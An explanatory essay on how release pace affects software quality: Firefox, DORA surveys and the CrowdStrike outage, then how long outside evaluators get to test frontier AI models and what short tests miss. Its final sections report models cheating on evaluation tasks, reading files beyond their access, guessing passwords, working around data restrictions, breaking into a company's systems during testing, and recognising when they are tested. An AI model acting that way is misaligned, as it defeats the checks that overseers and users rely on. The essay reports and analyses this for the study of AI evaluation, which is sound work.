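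These omissions can increase the number of faults even if nobody works overtime. They also make the number of known faults misleading, because a team that stops looking will report fewer. A manager may then take the decline in reports as a sign that the product is ready.

#### Projects already in trouble

Ebert and Jones observed that software with too many defects gets stuck in testing because it doesn't work. Defects can therefore cause time pressure as well as result from it. Verner and colleagues studied failed projects and found that the delivery date had affected development in 93% of them, that managers had underestimated the work in 81%, and that staff went unrewarded for long hours in 73%. Because so many of these problems occurred in the same projects, the percentages cannot show how much damage the overtime did.

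Van Oorschot and colleagues modelled a real project that had suffered from schedule pressure. When they gave the simulated team a later due date and changed nothing else, the total amount of work fell. This suggests that the original deadline had added work to the project, though the result depends on the model's assumption that pressure causes errors and overwork.

#### Reports from game development

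Video game studios are notorious for crunch, partly because they often announce release dates long in advance. The Polish studio CD Projekt Red put its staff on six-day weeks before releasing *Cyberpunk 2077* in December 2020. The game had so many faults on older consoles that Sony removed it from its online store about a week later. But the studio had already postponed the game twice that year, so the project was in difficulty before the six-day weeks began. Employees of Rockstar Games also described heavy overtime before the 2018 release of *Red Dead Redemption 2*, which critics praised highly. Neither case shows how the game would have turned out with shorter hours, and a successful release does not make up for the strain on staff.

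#### Time held in reserve

Some companies have tried to prevent the last-minute rush. Staudenmayer and colleagues studied a large software company that added buffer periods after several weeks of ordinary development. During a buffer, developers stopped writing code and had no assigned tasks, so they could deal with unexpected problems and reconsider the plan. Teams with buffers kept to their schedules better and met their release dates. Mann and Maurer found that overtime fell and customers became more satisfied after a company adopted Scrum, a method that divides a project into short cycles with frequent small deadlines.

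## Frequent releases and automated software tests

Until March 2011, Mozilla released a major new version of its web browser, Firefox, about once a year. It then switched to a release every six weeks, partly to compete with Google's Chrome.

A short release cycle can give programmers less reason to rush, even though it may look rushed. Suppose a new feature will miss the next release by two weeks. If the following release is a year away, the programmers have a strong reason to finish the feature hastily. They can hold it back and finish it properly if the following release is only six weeks away.

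Each release also contains fewer changes. A team that makes ten changes a week puts 520 into a yearly release and 60 into one made every six weeks. If the new version starts crashing, programmers have far fewer changes to examine. These advantages disappear if a manager shortens the cycle but expects as much in each release as before.

### How checking keeps up

In continuous integration, programmers add their work to a shared copy of the code at least daily, and each addition triggers the regression tests. A programmer who breaks something can find out within minutes, while the change is still fresh in their mind. Rerunning the tests takes little human effort, since most of the work is in writing them. But the tests catch only the kinds of failure that the people who wrote them had in mind, so companies rely on early users to find others.

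A staged rollout starts with a small share of users, which limits how many people those other failures can affect. If something goes wrong, the company can return users to the previous version, which is called a rollback.

*Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, by Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, describes how each version of Firefox passes through four channels, moving to the next after six weeks. Nightly has about 100,000 users, Aurora a million, Beta ten million and the main release more than 100 million. A fault that affects one user in 50,000 would reach about two people in Nightly, 20 in Aurora, 200 in Beta and 2,000 in the main release. A built-in tool reports crashes to Mozilla automatically. If a feature needs more work, Mozilla switches it off and leaves it for the next cycle.

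Releases are six weeks apart, but several versions move through the channels at once, so a feature still spends about 12 weeks in Aurora and Beta before its main release. However, many people in the first two channels are programmers, who are not typical users and may never use the browser in the ways that make it fail for others.

### Firefox before and after

The switch allows a before-and-after comparison of one product with largely the same staff. Khomh and colleagues compared Firefox 3.6 and 4, from the yearly system, with Firefox 5 to 9. They found no significant difference in the number of bugs users reported per day after release, or in the typical number of crashes per day. But the comparison included only two major versions from the old system, so it could easily miss a moderate difference. In the newer versions, crashes came sooner after users started the browser, and the researchers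 could not tell whether weaker testing or a few unlucky bugs were responsible.

The median time to fix a bug fell from 16 days to 6, but programmers fixed a smaller share of the bugs reported during testing. The median covers only fixed bugs, so it would also fall if a team fixed the easy ones and left the rest. Khomh and colleagues suspect that reports arrived faster than staff could sort them. In August 2011, about 2,600 Firefox bugs had gone untouched since the release of Firefox 4 five months earlier.

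A quick repair does not always reach users quickly. Da Costa, Treude and colleagues (2017) found that finished repairs and other resolved issues took a median of 57 days longer to get into a release under Mozilla's frequent-release system, possibly because they now had to pass through its release channels. Mozilla could still issue an unscheduled release for a critical fault.

Users adopted new versions sooner after release. Firefox 7 accounted for half of all crash reports within four weeks of its release, compared with nine weeks for Firefox 4. This matters for safety because old versions may contain security holes that Mozilla has already closed. But almost 20% of users stayed on old versions for a long time. Many of them were companies that could not keep up with the new schedule, so Mozilla created a version for them with 54 weeks of support.

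After its first six-week release, Mozilla argued that small, frequent releases improve quality. The comparison doesn't show an improvement, but it gives little sign of a general decline.

Testing changed much more. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues) examined 312,502 runs of 1,547 Firefox tests between 2006 and 2012. People ran most of these tests by hand. In one, the tester visited two websites, clicked Back twice and Forward twice, and checked that the right pages appeared.

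| | Yearly system | Six-week system |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs per day (median) | 51 | 127 |
| Different tests | Almost 1,100 for Firefox 4 | 270 for Firefox 5, 100 for Firefox 12 |
| Testers in the records | 6,010 | 105 |
| Operating systems per version | 12 to 17 | Usually 9 |
| Share of test runs in American English | 91% | 99% |

A Mozilla quality engineer told the researchers that the team had to "cut the fat" and concentrate on areas prone to failure. The engineer thought this focus was the new system's greatest strength, because testers could examine a few areas in depth, and that its weakest point was that it was hard to build a large community of volunteers as varied as Firefox's users. Mozilla therefore often heard about problems only after release, "in effect turning our release early adopters into beta testers".

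Some of the losses in the table are smaller than they look. The old system had 6,010 testers over about five years, and the new one had 105 over little more than one year. After adjustment for release length, the median fell only from 1.67 testers per day to 1. Mozilla also nearly doubled its team of contract testers and automated the tests in other languages, so those tests no longer appear in these records. But when Mäntylä and colleagues allowed for release length and gradual changes in the project, the six-week system was still associated with fewer distinct tests and fewer testers. The shorter releases accounted for the rise in test runs.

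Mozilla thus kept checking repeatedly for known risks but lost much of the variety in its manual testing. Volunteers with unusual computers are especially likely to find failures nobody has thought of. Khomh and colleagues counted only bugs linked to crashes, so their data would not show everything Mozilla lost. A menu that became unreadable in Finnish, for example, would not crash the browser.

### Do speed and stability go together?

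Firefox is one product, and there is little measured evidence from others. Khomh and colleagues mention that defects at Escrow.com fell by 70% after the company moved to two-week cycles, but it changed many other practices at the same time.

The best-known research across many companies comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a Google Cloud programme that grew out of surveys begun in 2013. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers. It measures throughput by how often a team releases, how long a finished change takes to reach users and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share made only to fix a fault in software already in use.

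DORA sorted respondents into seven groups. Two groups, which together made up almost 40% of respondents, did well on both throughput and stability, and DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability "is a myth". These two groups show that a team can have both. But another 15% of respondents were in a group with stable software and a slower pace, and the survey cannot show what would happen if those teams sped up.

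The main objection is that something else may cause both speed and stability. Suppose teams with good automated tests release every working day and 5% of their releases fail, while teams with poor tests release monthly and 20% fail. Frequent releases would then correlate with a lower failure rate, but releasing daily would not improve a team's tests. If a poorly tested team started releasing daily and its failure rate stayed at 20%, it would have 50 failures a year instead of two or three. Its releases would be smaller, which might lower the rate, but probably not by enough to offset 20 times as many releases. Even the well-tested team has about 12 failures a year, so each failure must also do little damage.

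Causation could also run the other way, since a team whose software rarely breaks can more easily release often. DORA adjusts for other differences between respondents and acknowledges the limits of observational data. Respondents estimated their own failure rates. DORA recruited many of them through social media, email and its own community, and others through a panel. People who follow research on good software practice may work for better-organised companies than most.

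### AI-assisted coding

AI tools have made writing code much faster, so data on their use can help show whether checks keep up. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. A year later, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but RedMonk (2025) noted that it was still associated with higher instability.

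Respondents who relied more on AI reported less stable releases even though they also reported better code. This may be because their releases were larger. If one change in 100 causes a failure, a release of ten changes fails about 10% of the time and a release of 20 changes about 18%. If AI doubles the number of changes in each release from ten to 20 and makes each change a fifth less likely to cause a failure, the failure rate still rises from about 10% to 15%. A team could avoid this increase by releasing twice as often, provided its tests and reviewers could handle the extra work.

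Google Cloud similarly says that a larger volume of changes leads to instability where automated testing is weak and feedback is slow. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that it was no surprise to see throughput improve before stability, because companies always face pressure to move faster. DORA looked for evidence that instability did less harm to products and staff where AI use was higher and found none, although some people argue that instability matters less if AI also speeds up repairs.

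The 2025 survey describes an earlier way of working, since 61% of its respondents had never used AI in a mode where it changes code without direct oversight. Newer company data also suggest that the gains depend on what happens after the code is written. *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (Powell and Schmitt, 2026) covers 28 million automated build-and-test runs at CircleCI, which sells this service. Average throughput rose by 59%, but almost all of the increase came from the top teams. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that AI more than doubled the number of code changes per month at Spotify, and that the company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollback.

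### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) shows how the fault passed several checks.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for attacks from inside the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. In February 2024 the company added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this method listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. At first this did no harm, because the detection rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers accepted any value for the 21st input and the software never had to look it up. One of the rules sent on 19 July required a particular value. The software tried to read a 21st input, went past the end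 of its list and crashed Windows.

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Automated tests during development | All 12 test cases used a wildcard in the 21st position |
| Stress test on 5 March | The test rule accepted any value |
| Four earlier updates in March and April | None of them used the 21st item |
| Automatic validation of the new rules | The validator assumed that the software supplied 21 items |

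More time would not have helped these checks find the fault. It had been in customers' software for 142 days, and CrowdStrike could have rerun the same 12 test cases every day without detecting it. A single test with a particular value in the 21st position would have revealed it, as would loading the new rules onto a few of the company's own computers. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released the rules because it trusted the March test, the validator and the earlier successful releases. It describes the update as part of regular operations, so the company does not seem to have been rushing to meet a deadline.

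The update reached so many computers because CrowdStrike skipped staged releases for detection rules so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. New versions of the software, by contrast, went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike treated the rules as data, separate from the program, although a bad rule could also crash a computer.

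CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. This protected computers that connected later, but many that had already crashed could not start properly to receive a fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Ten days after the outage, about 99% of the usual number of computers were back online.

A staged rollout would probably have prevented most of the damage. The crash came as soon as Windows next sent the software the relevant kind of data, so a trial on 1,000 computers should have exposed the fault within minutes. Delaying a security update can be risky because attackers may strike in the meantime, but this one was meant to gather information about possible new techniques, and waiting an hour would have done little harm. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for detection rules and let customers control when they receive them. It also added a check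 to stop the software reading past the end of the list, and it now tests every position in the list with a particular value.

### When fast release is safe

Frequent release depends on failures appearing quickly and on the company being able to undo them. CrowdStrike's failure appeared quickly, but the company had not released the update in stages, so it could not use early failures to protect other customers. It also could not undo a crash remotely.

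Suppose a company with ten million users releases a new version to 1% of them on Monday, 10% on Tuesday and everyone on Wednesday. A fault destroys files for one user in 1,000. About 100 people lose files if users notice the fault within an hour, but about 10,000 do if users notice it only after three days, when everyone has the new version. The company could extend the first stage to four days, but each release would then take longer. Some of the faults Wood described at Tandem appeared only after months of continuous running, and the first stage would have to last for months to catch faults like these.

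Rolling back a release restores the old program but does not necessarily repair the damage the new one did. It cannot make leaked passwords secret again, and damaged files can be recovered only if the company kept copies. This problem is much worse when a drug has injured a patient's liver, and it may also arise with an AI model once other people have copies of it.

Mäntylä and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that companies have managed to release frequently even where reliability is critical. Companies can make frequent releases safer by preparing for failure, for example by keeping backups and practising rollback. CrowdStrike added rollback tests to its plans only after the outage.

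## How much time AI evaluators get

Evaluators need to find an AI model's dangerous abilities before release, because a developer that later switches the model off cannot take back help it has already given to someone planning a cyberattack. Outside evaluators now usually get between a few days and three weeks to test a model.

### Test periods that developers have disclosed

Developers decide how long outside evaluators get and do not always disclose it. The table lists periods that developers or evaluators have made public. METR is a research nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

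| Developer | Model | Release | Evaluator | Time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | Invited experts | Unclear; recruitment began about 7 months before release | Unclear |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Several outside groups | "A number of weeks" | February 2024 checkpoint |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Invited experts | About 2.5 months before release | Several snapshots |
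| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Unclear |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | Unclear |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | Unclear |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | A week at most | Early snapshot |
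| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | More than one checkpoint |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | Unclear |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Unclear |
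| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Unclear |

The last two rows come from METR's own summaries of its tests of Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Opus 5.5. The times in the other rows come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen that quotes evaluators' reports and system cards (the safety reports developers publish with their models). These rows are less certain because Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the compilation and its human author checked only part of it.

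In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR worked with an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, 47 days before publishing them. Early access leaves more time to act on a worrying result, but the model can change in the meantime.

### Has the time become shorter?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, while testers of GPT-4 had six months. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

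The reply is more convincing for known checks than for the open-ended probing that OpenAI asked its GPT-4 experts to do. If the experts had stopped after three weeks, they would have missed the capabilities that took two months to find. But they were also learning how to test an unfamiliar kind of model, and experienced testers with better tools might find the same capabilities much sooner today.

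The table is consistent with the newspaper's account that testing time fell from months to weeks, but most of that fall had happened by September 2024, when METR had six days with o1-preview. The table also compares different kinds of work. OpenAI's invited experts tested GPT-4o at various stages of its training over several months. METR uses tasks it has already built, so it can produce results in a few days.

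METR's disclosed testing periods became longer. It had about a week with each of the three models it tested between September 2024 and February 2025, and two to three weeks with each of the five later ones in the table. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from about a week with Sonnet 4.5 and eight days with Opus 4.5 to three working days with Opus 4.6. But three tests are too few to establish a trend, and the US centre had about a week with both Opus models.

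Outside testers therefore probably had more time in 2023 than they do now, but there is no clear evidence of a general decline since late 2024. Two weeks of testing may also cover less than it used to, because newer models can attempt much longer tasks, which take more time and computing power.

### What the number of days leaves out

Developers and evaluators count days differently. OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks for o3 may be the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. A period of access may also include days when nobody could test. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release, but indicated that it had less time than that to test it.

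Two evaluators with ten days each may also get very different amounts of work done. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that researchers often have to share one connection to a model with other testers. The developer limits usage, and they reach the limit before they can finish a large evaluation.

Sharing a usage limit could make an evaluation take much longer. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it gave the model 170 tasks and allowed up to 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) for each attempt, although anything beyond about 5 million helped only modestly. At 5 million tokens per attempt, trying every task once would take 850 million. An evaluator allowed 500 million a day would finish in less than two days. If five evaluators shared that allowance equally, each would need eight and a half days to try every task once, which is most of a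 two-week test.

Evaluators can also learn about a model without running it. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Its own tests were a small addition. This approach makes good use of ten business days, but METR has to rely on what Anthropic tells it.

Developers also do much more testing than the table suggests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of the evaluations itself. Its staff had also used the model extensively in their daily work, and the company treated this as its most important evidence that the model could not replace its researchers. A short outside test may therefore follow a much longer internal one. But outsiders cannot easily tell how long the internal testing took, and the internal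 testers work for a company that wants to release the model.

Some outside assessments are not tied to a release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists broader risk assessments that ran from February to March 2026 and from August to October. METR had far more internal information when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research than when it tested Mythos 5.2. Such work can give evaluators time to think between releases, but it may miss a fault that first appears in the next model.

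The sample is also biased because the compilation leaves out models for which nobody published a length of access, and a developer may be more willing to disclose three weeks than three days. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI provided but not how long METR had access. In June 2026 METR tested Claude Mythos 5 with a minimal set of tasks meant to give a quick upper limit on its abilities, which may mean METR had less time than usual.

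Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* identifies the UK institute and Apollo Research as outside testers of the model OpenAI released in September 2026, and OpenAI describes both internal and external attempts to get past its safeguards. Neither fact shows how long the outside testers had. The table includes only one Google model, from 2024, so it offers no evidence about Google's current Gemini 4 models.

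### Why outside testers are short of time

Some testers told Axios that they now had far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. This may be consistent with METR's ten business days in September, because METR is among the best-known evaluators and a smaller organisation may get less. Axios did not name the testers, so readers cannot check how many there were or which models they meant.

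Tests are short partly because developers release models so often. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September. If METR had tested each model for the four weeks before its release, the first two tests would have overlapped by a week. METR was also working on its broader risk assessment at the time.

Frequent releases also leave less time to fix problems. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the model's release. If METR had found a serious problem, OpenAI would have had to fix it and retest the model within six days, or postpone the launch.

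Harder tests also cost more and take longer to prepare. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a test in which models attack software through serious, unpublished flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. An evaluator can prepare such a test months before a model arrives, but only if someone pays for it in advance.

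A developer that postpones a launch loses ground to its competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, an extra month of testing uses up a third of its lead. The company bears that loss itself, whereas other people may suffer most of the harm if it releases a dangerous model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a "race to the bottom" but maintains that a careful company can also push its rivals to adopt better practices, partly because talented people prefer to work there.

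Evaluators can't easily demand more time because developers usually give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". Chan attributes the short tests, limited access and expensive benchmarks to this dependence. An evaluator that publicly criticises a three-day test may not get to test the next model.

Developers keep some control over what METR publishes about their models. METR tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 under unpaid agreements, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries before METR approved the final text. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it did not change its conclusions and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions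 that relied on such information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When developers have slowed down

Competition has not prevented every delay. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6 Astra because the model could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI says it significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity by the model. Holding back a finished model can also give testers more time.

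On 18 August 2026, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company then paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The September pause also stopped evaluations of those models, so evaluators did not get 11 extra days to test them.

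Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

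*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay that gives the period as November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

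News reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delay to the model's release, while Amodei's essay refers to pretraining. If training and release both move back by six weeks, outside testers still get their usual ten business days. They would gain time only if Anthropic also waited longer between training and release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, which could give testers some of that extra time.

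Investors did not seem to object to the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is only weak evidence that slowing down costs a company little money, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and there were rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

More time before public release would also not prevent harm that happens earlier. Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing, without a person directing them. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests, so outsiders should start testing before training ends. Anthropic has promised a small step in this direction. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days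 before using the model in research to make later models more capable. The wait would give evaluators time to test the model first, if Anthropic gives them access at the start.

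## What short AI evaluations still measure and what they miss

Evaluators can run all their existing automated tests in two weeks, but they don't have time for some other work, such as building harder tests once a model has solved the old ones. Some weaknesses of AI evaluation would remain even if they had a year.

### Known tests

Benchmarks are easy to speed up because their questions do not depend on one another. If a model needs two minutes for each of 500 questions, one copy of the model takes almost 17 hours and 100 copies take ten minutes. Repeated tries can also run at the same time. A model that solves a task in one try out of 20 has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, and a 95% chance in 60. With enough computing power, a three-day test can therefore produce the same benchmark scores as a three-week one.

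But a benchmark score is only a stand-in for real risk, much as tumour shrinkage is for survival. In a ten-day assessment that Anthropic published in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, METR found that the model's abilities were very uneven. The model did much better than earlier Claude models on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, where every attempt gets a clear score. It fell short of human experts on two tasks that need more judgement, one in open-ended research and one in conceptual reasoning. METR suspects that much real AI research is closer to those two tasks, because feedback is rarer and more expensive than in most tests. It also thought that Anthropic might have trained the model on tasks like the speedrun. Another month of speedrun results would not have shown whether METR was right on either point.

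Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, so the company did not run those tasks for Mythos 5.1. It now uses a test called CoBench, in which a model gets the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below Claude Opus 5, even though staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. It may have scored lower than Opus 5 because it ran shorter investigations, in which case the score partly measures working habits.

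### Elicitation

The way testers set up a model can change the result much more. In 2024, METR had six days to test OpenAI's o1-preview. The model did badly at first in METR's usual agent setup, the software that lets a model use tools and see the results. It used tools and feedback poorly but was good at planning and suggesting the next step. METR changed the setup to use those strengths, and the model's performance rose to about the level of the best public model of the time. If METR had stopped testing before making this change, it would have reported a much weaker model. Even with the new setup, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

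Extra computers speed up this work only a little, because testers have to run the model, study its failures, think of a change and run it again. If each round takes a day and a half, testers can complete four rounds in six days and ten in 15 days.

A short test is therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network on the second day, the testers know it has that ability, but if it fails for six days, they may just not have found the right setup. The developer can shorten the search for that setup by sharing what its own staff have learned. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its agent software and let METR read the model's raw reasoning.

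### Harder tests

METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on a minimal set of tasks, made up of 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The results set a lower limit on the model's abilities but no upper limit, because the model did too well. It solved some tasks that no public model had solved before in METR's tests.

METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. It had run out of hard tasks that were ready to use, so more days with the model would not have been enough on their own.

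METR often summarises a model's abilities as a time horizon. A model with a time horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. In March 2026, METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that this estimate was already at the limits of METR's method.

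To measure a time horizon of 160 hours, evaluators need tasks that take people about four working weeks. They also have to find out how long each task takes, either by paying people to do it or by estimating. Several people can work on different tasks at once, but each task still takes about four weeks. Long tasks also slow down elicitation, since testers must wait for an attempt to finish before they can learn from it.

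An online summary titled *METR* describes one shortcut for preparing such tasks, which is to use unpublished research so that the model cannot have memorised the answer. Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main ideas in one such project, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to devise, implement and test the ideas Mythos Preview found.

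METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may force the organisation to measure some models late or skip them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Cheating and the need to read transcripts

Some models cheat on tests by exploiting faults in them or breaking their rules. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

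| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If testers leave out the five tasks it cheated on, the rate is 40%, but they lose half the evidence. METR lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks in this way, so the upper end of its middle estimate, which leaves out cheating, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

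METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could also have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success, however, treats exploiting a fault as skill. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR believes that the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats, so with more time, testers could have reworded the tasks, fixed their faults and run them again. But they would still have needed new tasks to measure a time horizon of 270 hours. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

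Testers also have to notice the cheating, which means reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. According to Anthropic, an outside partner found that in one of thousands of trials, Claude Fable 5.1 (the same model as Mythos 5.1 but with stricter safeguards) had exploited a weakness in a test to read files it should not have reached. When the partner searched its older records, it found that the earlier Claude Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic considered the incident minor, but it shows how easily testers can overlook a rare event already in their data.

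### Studies with human participants

Some risks depend on what people can do with a model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise that gave people 16 hours to work on one of two scientific scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without a model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

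People are not good judges of what they could have done without help, so a comparison group working without the model would give stronger evidence. This would add little time, since both groups could work in the same week, but testing a plan in a laboratory could take months. Participants also had significant practical problems with the tools, so the result may understate how much the model can help. To find out, Anthropic would have had to fix the tools and repeat the exercise, preferably with new participants.

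Surveys are faster but less reliable. Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company estimated that its overall progress had less than doubled. METR suspects that the staff overestimated the effect. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions.

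### Repairs that reach only the next model

An evaluation can also find a fault too late for the developer to fix it in that model. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discovered that some practice tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic then created a separate test of this behaviour, in which every Claude model it tested tried to guess the password every time. Mythos 5.1 took more extreme steps in about 20% of attempts.

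Anthropic then checked all its computer-use training tasks and found that about half either rewarded cheating or left room for it. It removed those tasks from future training runs until it could improve them. Mythos 5.1 went on sale with the habit, and only later models will benefit from the fix. Another week of testing would mostly have helped Anthropic better describe a fault it already knew about, and retraining the model would probably have taken much longer.

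In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described somewhat similar behaviour on real websites. Claude models had worked around data access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form when they should not have. The company found minimal real-world impact. These cases may have had a different cause, but they are a reason to take the habit seriously.

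### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research's preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo therefore considered the results weak evidence of how the model would behave in real use, and it gave no formal assessment. Better evidence would have required substantial new experiments, which Apollo expected to take a long time to develop.

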